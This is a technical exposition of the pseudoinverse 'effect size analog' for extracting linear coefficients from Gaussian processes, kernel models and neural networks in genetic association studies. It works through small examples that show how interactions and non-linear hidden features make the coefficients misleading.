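# Linear surrogates for measuring effect sizes in black-box models: the pseudoinverse projection and its limits with non-linear hidden features

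## Effect sizes, black-box models and hidden features

A linear surrogate is a linear function that an analyst fits to the outputs of a more complicated statistical model, such as a Gaussian process, a kernel regression or a neural network, to describe with a few coefficients what that model has learned. These models often predict better than linear regression, but they don't give each input variable a single coefficient with a sign and a unit, as linear regression does. Between 2015 and 2020, the statistician Lorin Crawford and several groups of co-authors developed a way to obtain such coefficients. They regress the model's fitted values on the input variables, using a matrix called the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, and call the resulting coefficients the effect size analog. The computation is short, but the coefficients are harder to interpret, and their meaning depends on both the shape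 of the fitted function and the data.

### What a regression coefficient says

Take a table with n rows, one per observation, and p columns, one per variable. Statisticians call it the design matrix, X. Linear regression describes an outcome y, a list of n numbers, as

y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds one coefficient per variable and ε is noise. The coefficient βⱼ has a plain reading: raise variable j by one unit, leave every other variable where it is, and the predicted outcome moves by βⱼ. It moves by the same amount for every observation. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, treat this as the ideal case of an interpretable effect, and point out how quickly it fails. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is linear only on the scale of log-odds. One and the same coefficient therefore moves the predicted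 risk about 25 times as far for a patient near 50% as for a patient near 1%.

Many tools for explaining complicated models only rank the variables by importance. A ranking is enough for some purposes, but it leaves out the direction and size of each effect. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025) lists coefficients for single genetic variants in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. The coefficients are in units of roughly one standard deviation of the trait. One extra copy of a variant on chromosome 11 is associated with triglycerides 0.258 higher (standard error 0.004) and cholesterol only 0.071 higher. A variant on chromosome 1 is associated with a level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, that is 0.061 lower.

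A more technical reason to want coefficients is that most standard procedures for choosing variables require them. *Bayesian Approximate Kernel Regression with Variable Selection* (Crawford, Wood and colleagues, 2015) observes that these procedures, including stepwise selection and the lasso, use the size of the coefficients and the correlations among them.

### Genetic association studies

Crawford and his co-authors built the method for genetics, which explains most of their choices. A genome-wide association study looks for places in the genome where differences between people are associated with a trait or disease. Most of these places are single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, where one letter of DNA varies. Each person's value for a SNP is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies they carry of a reference version. The usual analysis runs a regression for each SNP, often with age, sex and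 ancestry as further variables. According to *Genetic Polymorphisms in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a review, a study tests hundreds of thousands to millions of variants this way and detects associations. Finding the variant that causes the effect takes further work, since neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The approach has still been productive, and *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*, which describes the field's central database, reports more than 625,000 lead associations from close to 7,000 publications.

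The tables have more columns (SNPs) than rows (people). In the 2015 simulations of Crawford and colleagues, 500 people have 2,000 SNPs each. Adding people does not necessarily change this, because the number of genotyped SNPs has grown too. The UK Biobank analysis by Fu and colleagues covers 291,273 people and 459,792 SNPs.

Geneticists also suspect that variants interact. The simplest model of an interaction, or *epistasis*, between two SNPs is

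y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂.

Here an extra copy at the first SNP changes the outcome by β₁ + β₁₂x₂, which depends on the second SNP. Adding a product term for every pair of SNPs to an ordinary regression is infeasible at scale, because 459,792 SNPs form about 106 billion pairs, not counting triples.

Researchers disagree about how common interactions between genetic variants are. One reason to look for them is "missing heritability", the gap between the inherited variation that twin and family studies estimate and the part that known variants explain. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* suggests interactions as a possible cause and describes them as increasingly recognised to be ubiquitous. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), however, write in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* that researchers have found few statistical interactions in humans,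 and that these account for little of the variation in traits. They also describe a study of gene activity that reported 30 interactions that had held up in two outside datasets. A later analysis with fuller sequencing found that none stayed significant once the model included the strongest single variant nearby. The original paper has since been retracted.

Newer and larger studies do find some interactions. Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, identify 144 interactions affecting 52 of 97 traits. Fu and colleagues, with a different test, find 16 signals across 12 of 53 traits. In their most lopsided case, a variant's interactions with the rest of the genome explain about 1.4% of the variation in lipoprotein A, a blood lipid, while its additive effect explains 0.03%. So interactions can outweigh the additive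 effect at a particular variant and still be a small part of the total variation. Least squares also assigns part of any interaction to the additive coefficients of the variants involved, so a modest interaction total is compatible with a good deal of underlying interaction.

### Hidden features

A kernel model avoids listing the interactions. It predicts by similarity instead. The common Gaussian kernel scores the similarity of two people with variables x and x′ as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2θ²), where θ sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and the fitted function is

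f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

The power series of this kernel contains products of the variables of every order, so the model includes interactions without anyone having to specify them. However, it has one weight α for each person in the data and none for any SNP.

The same function can be written in a form closer to a regression. Crawford and colleagues' 2015 model replaces the kernel with random Fourier features. For each feature k, it draws a vector of frequencies ωₖ from a normal distribution and a phase bₖ between 0 and 2π, then computes √(2/d)·cos(ωₖ·x + bₖ), where d is the number of features. With enough features, the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors approximates the kernel as closely as one likes, and the fitted function becomes a weighted sum of cosines. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions with a kernel as its covariance, has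 a similar expansion into weighted basis functions.

Neural networks fit the pattern too. Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, write a network's output, before any final transformation, as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, plus a constant. In all these cases

**f** = Zw.

The vector **f** holds the fitted function's values at the n observations. The matrix Z has one row per observation and one column per *hidden feature*. A hidden feature is a quantity the model computes from the inputs and uses for its output, here a cosine, a basis function or a unit's activation. The vector w holds the weights. A constant term can be added to Z as a column of ones.

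This looks like linear regression, and in w it is. The trouble is that wₖ belongs to hidden feature k, and each hidden feature may depend on all p variables at once. The slope of the fitted function in variable j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σₖ wₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ.

If the hidden features were the variables themselves, the sum would reduce to wⱼ, the ordinary coefficient. If they are cosines, each term contains −ωₖⱼ sin(ωₖ·x + bₖ), which changes size and sign as x changes, so the same variable can raise the prediction for one person and lower it for another. *NIMO* (2025) presents one solution, a network with a separate linear part whose coefficients stay interpretable, but this requires choosing the model for its interpretability from the start. Someone who already has a Gaussian process still lacks effect sizes, which *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods* (Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues,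 2018) calls a "noteworthy downside". The paper says this doesn't harm prediction but is a problem when the aim is to find the variants behind the prediction.

### Global and local surrogates

One response is to leave the model as it is and fit a simpler one to its behaviour. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, defines a surrogate as an interpretable model that copies a black box, and notes that building one requires only the black box's inputs and outputs. Surrogates need not be linear. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues discuss several kinds of "mimic" model, including decision trees, which are easy to read but struggle to match a deep network, and random forests, which match it better but can take long to train. A linear surrogate is among the easier ones to read. Any surrogate can be judged by its *fidelity*, which for a linear surrogate means the share of the variance of f that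 it reproduces on some stated set of inputs.

A global surrogate covers a whole dataset with one set of coefficients, while a local surrogate covers the neighbourhood of a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words deleted, and runs the model on each. It weights the copies by their closeness to the original, then fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results. These coefficients describe the model near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the other way round.

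Both local and global linear surrogates can fail. A network may be strongly non-linear even within a small neighbourhood, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of LIME's linear surrogates falls drastically as the network being explained grows more complex. The analyst must also choose the width of the neighbourhood, and Scholbeck and colleagues cite evidence that LIME's results depend strongly on that choice. A global surrogate needs no such setting, but it averages over everyone in the data. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe how a single model fitted to several equally large groups may fit none of them. The same can happen when the data are a black box's outputs. If a higher dose raises the predicted recovery of half the patients and lowers that of the other half by as much, a global linear surrogate can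 give dose a coefficient near zero, although the black box uses dose for every patient.

The effect size analog is a global surrogate fitted by least squares. The fitting is less straightforward in genetics, where data tables often have more columns than rows.

### The pseudoinverse

Least squares finds coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared errors between Xβ and a target. The algebra is the same whether the target is the original outcome y or a model's fitted values. When X has more columns than rows, or when some columns duplicate others, many β fit equally well. The pseudoinverse, written X†, gives one of them.

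Its definition goes through the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix of rank r (r being the number of linearly independent columns) as

X = USVᵀ, and then X† = VS⁻¹Uᵀ.

The r columns of U are patterns across observations, and the r columns of V are patterns across variables. S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values, which link each pattern in U to its partner in V. Applied from right to left, the factors of X† compute how much of each observation pattern the target contains, divide each amount by the matching singular value, and use the results as weights to combine the variable patterns. Any part of the target orthogonal to all the patterns in U contributes nothing to the result.

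Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) prove in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction* that X†y is always the least-squares solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The form of this solution depends on the rank of X.

- **Full column rank** (r = p, which requires at least as many observations as variables). Only one solution exists, X† equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the result is ordinary least squares. The fit usually leaves some error.
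- **Full row rank** (r = n, which requires at least as many variables as observations). X† equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ and the fit is exact: Xβ reproduces the target at every observation, whatever the target is. If p is larger than n, infinitely many other coefficient vectors do so too.
- **Deficient rank** (r smaller than both n and p). The fit is in general not exact, and the solution is not unique either.

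A small example of deficient rank has two observations of two identical variables, with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) and targets 1 and 3. Only the sum of the two coefficients affects the fit, and the best sum is 1.4. The pseudoinverse returns (0.7, 0.7). The vector (1.4, 0) fits equally well, but the sum of its squared coefficients is twice as large.

X†y has the smallest norm of all least-squares solutions because any other solution is X†y + v, where v is a nonzero vector with Xv = 0. Such a v is at right angles to X†y, so the squared lengths add and the other solution is longer. Shen and colleagues also note that the ridge regression solution, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, approaches X†y as the penalty shrinks to zero. Both properties make the choice of X†y systematic, but they are properties of the rule, and the two-row table gives no reason to prefer an equal split over (1.4,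 0).

### Posterior distributions

Crawford and his co-authors worked with Bayesian models, which give a range of plausible functions where other methods give a single best fit. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before the data come in. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible value. The result, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the *posterior distribution*:

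posterior ∝ likelihood × prior.

In Crawford and colleagues' Gaussian process version, **f** has a normal prior with mean zero and covariance K, the n × n matrix of kernel similarities. Given the noise variance τ², the posterior for **f** is also normal, with mean K(K + τ²I)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. Since τ² is also unknown, a sampler repeatedly draws **f** and τ² in turn.

In the 2015 kernel model and the neural network version, the uncertainty in **f** = Zw is simpler because Z is fixed and only the weights w are uncertain. The kernel model draws its random cosines once and keeps them, and Ish-Horowicz and colleagues use single estimates for the network's inner layers. For the network, they approximate the posterior of w by independent normal distributions, which makes **f** normal as well.

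Each draw of **f** is a complete set of fitted values, which X† maps to a vector of coefficients. Together, the draws give an average and a spread for each coefficient. The spread reflects uncertainty about which function the data support, but not the error from approximating a non-linear function with a linear one. A coefficient can therefore have a very narrow posterior even when the surrogate reproduces little of the model.

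## How the pseudoinverse turns a fitted model into coefficients

The effect size analog of a fitted function is the vector

β̃ = X†**f**,

with one entry β̃ⱼ for each of the p variables. The formula contains neither the outcome y nor anything about the inside of the model. If two models have the same fitted values at the n observations, they get the same coefficients, however much they differ elsewhere.

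### The procedure

The computation has four steps.

1. Fit the model to the design matrix X and the outcome y. In their 2018 paper, Crawford and colleagues use a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel, whose width θ they set to the median distance between pairs of observations.
2. Evaluate the fitted function at the n observations. The results form the vector **f**.
3. Multiply **f** by X†.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every posterior draw of **f** to get a distribution for each coefficient.

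X† depends only on the observed variables, so it needs computing only once. According to its documentation, the R function *RATE*, which also ranks the variables, needs only X and a matrix of draws of **f** from a model the user has already fitted. The matrix has B rows, one per draw, and n columns. Multiplying it by the transpose of X† gives all B coefficient vectors at once.

If **f** has a normal posterior with mean m and covariance V, the posterior of β̃ can be computed without sampling. It is also normal, with mean X†m and covariance X†V(X†)ᵀ. This applies to the Gaussian process once the noise variance is fixed, and to the approximate posterior that Ish-Horowicz and colleagues use for neural networks.

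The model also does not have to be Bayesian. Crawford and colleagues call the effect size analog a summary statistic that an analyst can derive after fitting any model, and they suggest the bootstrap as another way to estimate uncertainty. The analyst would refit the model to many resampled versions of the data and convert each refitted function into coefficients. They leave open how useful this would be.

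The formula has no intercept. The 2018 paper assumes that every column of X has mean zero and standard deviation one. With mean-zero columns, adding an intercept would not change the coefficients, because X† turns any constant vector into zeros. With raw genotypes of 0, 1 and 2, omitting the intercept would force the surrogate to equal zero for a person whose genotypes are all zero, and the coefficients would partly reflect the average level of **f**. Standardizing also makes each coefficient refer to one standard deviation of a genotype instead of one extra copy of a variant.

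### From kernel regression to Gaussian processes

The effect size analog first appeared in the 2015 paper by Crawford, Wood, Zhou and Mukherjee on approximate kernel regression. There, Z holds the random Fourier features, so the formula is β̃ = X†Zw. The sampler uses a smaller set of factors of the kernel matrix. After each draw, it converts the factor weights into β̃ deterministically, so it outputs coefficients with every draw.

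Crawford and colleagues set the number of random features equal to the number of variables, p, partly because they say this lets them define a map from kernel functions to p coefficients. The formula doesn't need this restriction, since X†Zw has p entries however many features Z contains.

Crawford, Flaxman, Runcie and West drop the restriction in their 2018 paper. When a Gaussian process has infinitely many basis functions, nobody can write out all their weights, but the sampler directly draws **f**, the product of features and weights at the n observations. Crawford and colleagues still ask for a "well-defined feature map" but accept several, including a Cholesky factor of the kernel matrix (a triangular matrix that gives the kernel matrix when multiplied by its own transpose). For a given **f**, the choice of feature map doesn't affect β̃.

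### Four observations by hand

Suppose two variables take the values −1 and 1, each combination occurs once, and the black box has learned

f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂.

The two columns of X are at right angles and each has squared length 4. That makes X† equal to Xᵀ/4, so each coefficient is the inner product of its column with **f**, divided by 4.

β̃₁ = (−1·1 + −1·−5 + 1·−1 + 1·5)/4 = 8/4 = 2

β̃₂ = (−1·1 + 1·−5 + −1·−1 + 1·5)/4 = 0/4 = 0

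The surrogate is therefore 2x₁.

| Observation | x₁ | x₂ | f | Surrogate | f minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The fitted values have mean zero and a sum of squares of 52. The surrogate's sum of squares is 16, so its fidelity is 16/52, or about 0.31. The other 36 comes from the interaction. The coefficient of x₂ is zero, even though changing x₂ alone lowers f by 6 between observations 1 and 2 and raises it by 6 between observations 3 and 4.

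### The direction of the projection

The vectors that can be written as Xb, for some choice of coefficients b, form the *column space* of the genotype matrix X. Least squares projects the function vector **f** onto this space by finding the point closest to **f**, which is XX†**f**. The effect size analog β̃ is a set of coordinates for this projection. In the example, the projection is (−2, −2, 2, 2) and the coordinates are (2, 0). The 2018 paper formally defines the effect size analog as the result of projecting X onto **f**, which reverses the direction of the projection.

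Taken literally, the published wording means projecting the column x₁ onto **f**, which gives a different result. The multiple of **f** closest to x₁ is 8/52, or about 0.15. This is the slope from regressing the variable on the fitted function, and it has the wrong units for an effect size. The paper's formula is correct, and so is the code if it follows the formula, but the sentence describes the projection in reverse. *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford, 2023), a later paper from the same group, correctly projects the function onto the column space of the data.

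### Is the surrogate close to the function?

The 2018 paper justifies treating these coefficients as effect sizes by arguing that **f** ≈ Xβ̃ on the n observations. If that is so, the coefficients reproduce the black box's predictions on those observations, and reading them is almost as good as reading the black box.

No linear function of the variables comes closer to **f** on the sample than the least-squares surrogate, but the surrogate can still fit poorly. In the example, its fidelity is 0.31 and it predicts the wrong sign for two of the four observations. If the function were 3x₁x₂ alone, both coefficients would be zero and the surrogate would predict zero for every observation.

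The 2015 paper claims that an accurate linear approximation exists for kernels of a certain type when there are many more variables than observations. In that setting, algebra usually makes the fit on the sample exact, whatever the function is. The 2018 paper states the approximation without that condition, and its first demonstration of the method, with 2,000 simulated people and 25 SNPs, is far from meeting it. With so many more observations than variables, whether **f** ≈ Xβ̃ holds depends on the function. The analyst has both sides of the approximation and can easily check it by computing the fidelity for every draw.

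### Which functions share the same coefficients?

The other argument is about uniqueness. A map is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Crawford and colleagues state that the map from **f** to β̃ is injective "modulo the null space of the genotypic matrix", meaning that two functions get the same coefficients only if their difference is in that null space.

The statement uses the wrong null space. The null space of X contains the vectors v for which Xv = 0. Each v is a list of p coefficients, one per variable, but the difference between two vectors of fitted values is a list of n numbers, one per observation. The paper compares its claim to linear regression, where two coefficient vectors that differ by such a v do produce the same fitted values. But that fact concerns the map from coefficients to fitted values, whereas the effect size analog maps fitted values to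 coefficients.

The correct statement uses the transpose:

X†**f** = X†**g** exactly when Xᵀ(**f** − **g**) = 0.

Two functions have the same coefficients exactly when the difference between their fitted values is orthogonal to every observed variable. If X has rank r, these differences form a space of n − r dimensions. For 2,000 people and 25 SNPs, that is at least 1,975 of the 2,000 dimensions, so the map from fitted values to coefficients is not injective, and a function can't be recovered from its coefficients alone.

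In the four-row table, the space has two dimensions and is spanned by the constant 1 and the product x₁x₂. The functions 2x₁, 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ and 7 + 2x₁ − 100x₁x₂ all have coefficients (2, 0). A Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel can produce any of them, since its prior gives positive density to every set of fitted values at distinct observations.

The 2015 paper makes a related claim about a different map, from the feature weights w to β̃. It considers only weights that are combinations of the feature vectors of the n people, and assumes that the approximate kernel matrix ZZᵀ is positive definite. Different weights then give different fitted values, and the paper concludes that the coefficients must differ as well. This also requires X to have rank n, because otherwise X† can map two different vectors of fitted values to the same coefficients.

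How much this gap matters depends on the shape of the table. With only as many features as variables, ZZᵀ can be positive definite only if there are at least as many variables as observations, so the 2015 claim never applied to tables with more rows than columns. In wide tables, the assumption about X often nearly holds. Centring the columns reduces the rank to at most n − 1, but if nothing else is wrong, the coefficients then miss only a constant added to all fitted values, which is harmless. The gap becomes a problem in the extension to Gaussian processes, because the kernel matrix there can be positive definite even when observations vastly outnumber variables.

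By the same algebra, the posterior of β̃ can omit uncertainty about an interaction. Suppose the data determine the linear part of the function but not the interaction, so that the draws of the function have the form 2x₁ + a·x₁x₂, with a varying from draw to draw. For a = 1, 3 and 10, the fidelity of the surrogate is 0.80, 0.31 and 0.04, but the coefficients are always (2, 0). Their posterior therefore has no spread, and an analyst who looked only at the coefficient draws could not tell that the size of the interaction is uncertain.

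### Why not regress the outcome itself?

Because the surrogate is linear, it may be unclear what fitting a black-box model first adds. The analyst could have computed X†y directly from the original outcomes, without a Gaussian process.

Crawford and colleagues write that when only additive effects drive a trait, the effect size analog is the same as the ordinary least-squares estimate. This is a reasonable approximation. In a small simulation with four variables, they found the two almost identical, with an average correlation of about 1. But the correlation would be just as high if one set of coefficients were a shrunken copy of the other, and some shrinkage is expected because the posterior mean K(K + τ²I)⁻¹y is a smoothed version of y.

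A linear kernel makes this precise. Take K = XXᵀ/p, the standard choice in genetic mixed models. Since X†XXᵀ = Xᵀ, the effect size analog of the posterior mean is

β̃ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + pτ²I)⁻¹y,

which is ridge regression with penalty pτ². So even when model and truth are both perfectly linear, the method returns ridge coefficients and not least-squares ones. With a Gaussian kernel the smoothing follows a different pattern, but it is still smoothing.

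This probably explains part of another result in the 2018 paper. Crawford and his co-authors simulated 500 observations of 250 variables, of which 30 affected the outcome. They trained on 80% of the observations and predicted the rest with the effect size analog and with least-squares coefficients. The effect size analog did better in most settings, each tested on 100 datasets. The gap was clearest when the variables explained only a quarter of the variance or when interactions were present. They call this unsurprising, since the analog's coefficients come from a function estimated in a non-linear space.

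However, both sets of predictions are linear in the variables, so neither can contain an interaction. A simpler explanation is that least squares is very noisy with 250 coefficients and 400 training observations, unmodelled interactions add to the noise, and smoothing y first removes some of it. The test did not include ridge regression for comparison. The 2015 paper did, and the kernel-based coefficients still predicted better. Across 129 traits in mice, Crawford and colleagues report an average squared prediction error of 0.880 for these coefficients and 1.170 for Bayesian ridge regression. So the kind of smoothing seems to matter as well as the amount. In either case, the gain is a better linear predictor, which is useful but is not evidence that the coefficients describe the non-linear part of the function.

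### "All else constant"

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues give the coefficients "the usual interpretation", which is that raising variable j by one, with everything else held constant, raises f by β̃ⱼ. They attribute this interpretation to earlier work by Crawford and co-authors.

In the four-row example, neither coefficient gives the effect of raising its variable by one. The formula is f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by one increases f by 5 if x₂ is 1 and decreases it by 1 if x₂ is −1, but the coefficient implies an increase of 2 in both cases. Raising x₂ by one increases f by 3 if x₁ is 1 and decreases it by 3 if x₁ is −1, but the coefficient implies no change. Extrapolation doesn't explain these differences, because the jumps of +6 and −6 computed earlier were between rows of the table.

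When the jth variable rises by one and the others are held fixed, the surrogate Xβ̃ always rises by β̃ⱼ. The model f also rises by β̃ⱼ if it is linear and no column of X is a linear combination of the others, since X†Xb then equals b. Both conditions are necessary in general. For example, if f is 1.4 times the first of two identical columns, the pseudoinverse again splits the coefficient equally, giving each column 0.7, but raising the first variable by one with the second held fixed raises f by 1.4.

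Read as average changes, the coefficients are correct for the four-row table, where the averages are 2 and 0. But this depends on every combination of the variables occurring equally often, and even there the average of 0 comes from changes of +3 and −3, so it doesn't match any individual case. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues concede much of this a page later, in a list of limitations, where they write that the projection evaluates only the part of the function "linearly associated with each feature". That seems hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation, unless the interpretation is about the surrogate.

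An analyst who suspects a particular interaction can give the surrogate a column for it. With x₁x₂ as a third column, the four-row table yields coefficients (2, 0, 3) and a fidelity of 1, and the effect of raising x₁ by one is 2 + 3x₂. In their four-variable simulation, Crawford and colleagues left the Gaussian process unchanged, added the product of two interacting variables to the design matrix used for the projection, and recovered both the additive and the interaction effects accurately. Without the extra column, the two interacting variables had received the largest coefficients, but the plain projection doesn't reliably identify the right variables, since it gave x₂ a coefficient of zero in the four-row table. The extra column helps only an analyst who already knows which product to add.

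## How non-linear hidden features enter the coefficients

If a model computes its output as **f** = Zw, the effect size analog X†**f** becomes

β̃ = X†(Zw) = (X†Z)w.

The matrix X†Z has one row per observed variable and one column per hidden feature. Column k contains the coefficients from regressing hidden feature k, on its own, on the observed variables. These are the feature's *loadings*. Writing ℓⱼₖ for the loading of variable j in hidden feature k, and m for the number of hidden features,

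β̃ⱼ = ℓⱼ₁w₁ + ℓⱼ₂w₂ + … + ℓⱼₘwₘ.

Each coefficient is therefore found by multiplying the variable's loading on each hidden feature by that feature's output weight, then summing over the features. A coefficient can be zero because the variable has no loadings or because its contributions through different hidden features cancel. Since the projection is linear in the output, the identity is exact as long as the output is linear in the hidden features, however non-linear the features themselves are.

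The surrogate misses the remainder

**f** − Xβ̃ = (I − XX†)Zw.

Column k of (I − XX†)Z is the non-linear part of hidden feature k, meaning the part that no linear function of the observed variables reproduces at the n observations. With centred variables, it also contains the feature's average, which only shifts **f** and doesn't affect the fidelity. If X has full row rank, the non-linear part of every feature is zero, even when the features are strongly non-linear.

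### Cosines and kernel factors

In the 2015 kernel model, each column of Z is a random cosine. *Wind field reconstruction with adaptive random Fourier features* describes such a model as a neural network with one hidden layer and a trigonometric activation function. The frequencies are the network's inner weights. For a Gaussian kernel, the frequencies are normally distributed because the kernel's Fourier transform is Gaussian, as *Fast and Fourier features for transfer learning of interatomic potentials* explains.

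The loadings of a cosine depend on how much it bends over the range of the data. Suppose the variables are independent and standard normal, with many more observations than variables, and let s be the length of the frequency vector ω. Apart from a constant factor, the loading of variable j in cos(ω·x + b) is then

−ωⱼ sin(b) exp(−s²/2).

A cosine with phase b = 0 is symmetric around the origin, so all its loadings are zero. Over random phases, the linear parts account for a share s²/(exp(s²) − 1) of the cosines' total variance. This share is 0.77 for s² = 0.5, 0.58 for s² = 1 and 0.07 for s² = 4. If the kernel width is the median distance between observations, as in the 2018 paper, s² is close to 0.5 when there are many independent standardized variables. Functions drawn from the prior with this kernel width are thus roughly three-quarters linear before the model is fitted to any outcomes.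 A narrower kernel has higher frequencies and smaller loadings.

To get the smaller set of factors for the 2015 sampler, Crawford and colleagues factor the approximate kernel matrix ZZᵀ as QΛQᵀ and use the leading eigenvectors, the columns of Q, as hidden features with weights u. In their simulations they keep enough eigenvectors to explain 95% of the cumulative variance. The prior variance of each weight is proportional to its eigenvalue, so the model shrinks the weights of minor eigenvectors more. To obtain β̃, they first convert u back into cosine weights with

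w = (ΛQᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z)⁻¹u.

The matrix in brackets has one row per eigenvector and one column per cosine, so it has an ordinary inverse only if the two numbers are equal. With the pseudoinverse in its place, the conversion works and simplifies a good deal. The bracket equals QᵀZ, the product Zw equals Qu, and the coefficients are

β̃ = (X†Q)u.

This is again loadings times weights, with eigenvectors instead of cosines.

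### The last layer of a Bayesian network

In the network of Ish-Horowicz and colleagues, Z holds the activations of the last hidden layer, and only the output weights are uncertain. The loadings are therefore fixed, and the posterior mean of β̃ⱼ is the sum of loadings times mean weights. If vₖ is the variance of wₖ, the posterior covariance of two coefficients is

cov(β̃ᵢ, β̃ⱼ) = ℓᵢ₁ℓⱼ₁v₁ + … + ℓᵢₘℓⱼₘvₘ.

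Two coefficients are correlated when their variables load on the same hidden features and the products don't cancel. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues replace X† with a covariance because their inputs are often highly correlated. The identity holds for any linear projection, so it still applies when the loadings are computed using the covariance.

The number of hidden units limits the uncertainty that this posterior can represent. In the simulations, the network has 100 input variables but only 16 units in its last hidden layer. Every draw of the coefficients is a combination of 16 columns of loadings, so the draws span at most 16 of the 100 dimensions. Retraining the network from a different starting point would generally produce different activations and loadings, but the posterior doesn't include this variation because the inner weights are single estimates.

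### Why the projection comes before the link function

A model for yes-or-no outcomes usually turns **f** into a probability with a link function such as the sigmoid, σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Both the 2015 kernel model and the network apply the link function after combining the hidden features linearly. In their classification experiments, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues also rank variables using the values of **f** before the sigmoid.

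One reason is that the probabilities σ(Zw) are not linear in w, so they can't be written exactly as loadings times weights, and a normal posterior for w doesn't make them normally distributed.

The sigmoid also makes linear functions non-linear. On the four-observation table, where x₁ and x₂ each take the values −1 and 1, let f = 2x₁ + x₂. Before the sigmoid, the coefficients are (2, 1), and adding 3 to f doesn't change them because the projection ignores constants. After the sigmoid, projecting the probabilities gives about (0.34, 0.11) without the added constant and (0.15, 0.10) with it. Adding the constant also lowers the fidelity from 1 to 0.79, because the probabilities flatten out near one and the flattening looks like an interaction. The coefficients of the probabilities therefore depend on how common the outcome is, even when the effects on the log-odds scale are the same.

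The coefficients are in log-odds, so an analyst who wants differences in risk still has to convert them for particular people.

### Two hidden units

A small network can show how non-linear parts combine. A rectified linear unit, a common type of hidden unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take two of them on the four-observation table:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

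The first equals 2 when both variables are 1 and zero otherwise, and the second equals 2 when both are −1 and zero otherwise. On these four observations they can also be written as

z₁ = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂,

z₂ = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂.

The loadings are (0.5, 0.5) for z₁ and (−0.5, −0.5) for z₂. A linear surrogate captures two-thirds of the variance of either unit, but not the interaction. Depending on the weights, the output f = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ can still range from fully linear to not linear at all.

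| w₁ | w₂ | Function on the table | Coefficients | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 + 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.25x₁x₂ | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5x₁x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 + 0.25(x₁ + x₂) + 0.75x₁x₂ | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + x₁x₂ | (0, 0) | 0 |

With weights (1, −1), the interactions cancel, so the surrogate is exact. Weights (1, 1) cancel the linear parts and give f = |x₁ + x₂|. Both coefficients are then zero, although changing either variable always changes f by 2.

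Non-linear hidden features thus don't have to harm the surrogate, but they can make it useless. The outcome depends on whether their non-linear parts cancel when the output weights combine them. An analyst can't tell this from the fidelity of each unit, which is two-thirds for both units in every row of the table, and so has to measure fidelity on **f** itself.

In the top row the cancellation holds for all inputs, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) equals t for every number t. Agreement on the sample doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs. For example, a hidden feature x₁³ equals x₁ when x₁ is −1 or 1, so it looks linear in the table, but at x₁ = 0.5 it is 0.125.

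### What happens to interactions

The 2018 paper by Crawford and colleagues describes each coefficient as a weighted sum of higher-order interactions between one variable and all the others. Treating products of variables as hidden features makes it possible to check this description with the identity. If the variables are independent with mean zero, the product x₁x₂ has a loading of zero on every variable in a large sample, so a pure pairwise interaction contributes nothing to any coefficient. The product x₁x₂² does contribute, because its loading on x₁ is non-zero. The description can therefore be technically right even when pairwise interactions, the most familiar kind, have a weight of zero.

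Pairwise products behave differently if they use raw genotype counts. Writing μ₁ and μ₂ for the average counts,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + μ₂x₁ + μ₁x₂ − μ₁μ₂.

The raw product contains additive effects of both variants. This may explain why ordinary linear models in the 2015 simulations had fairly high power to detect 25 SNPs that affected the trait only through pairwise products, when interactions made up 80% of the genetic variance.

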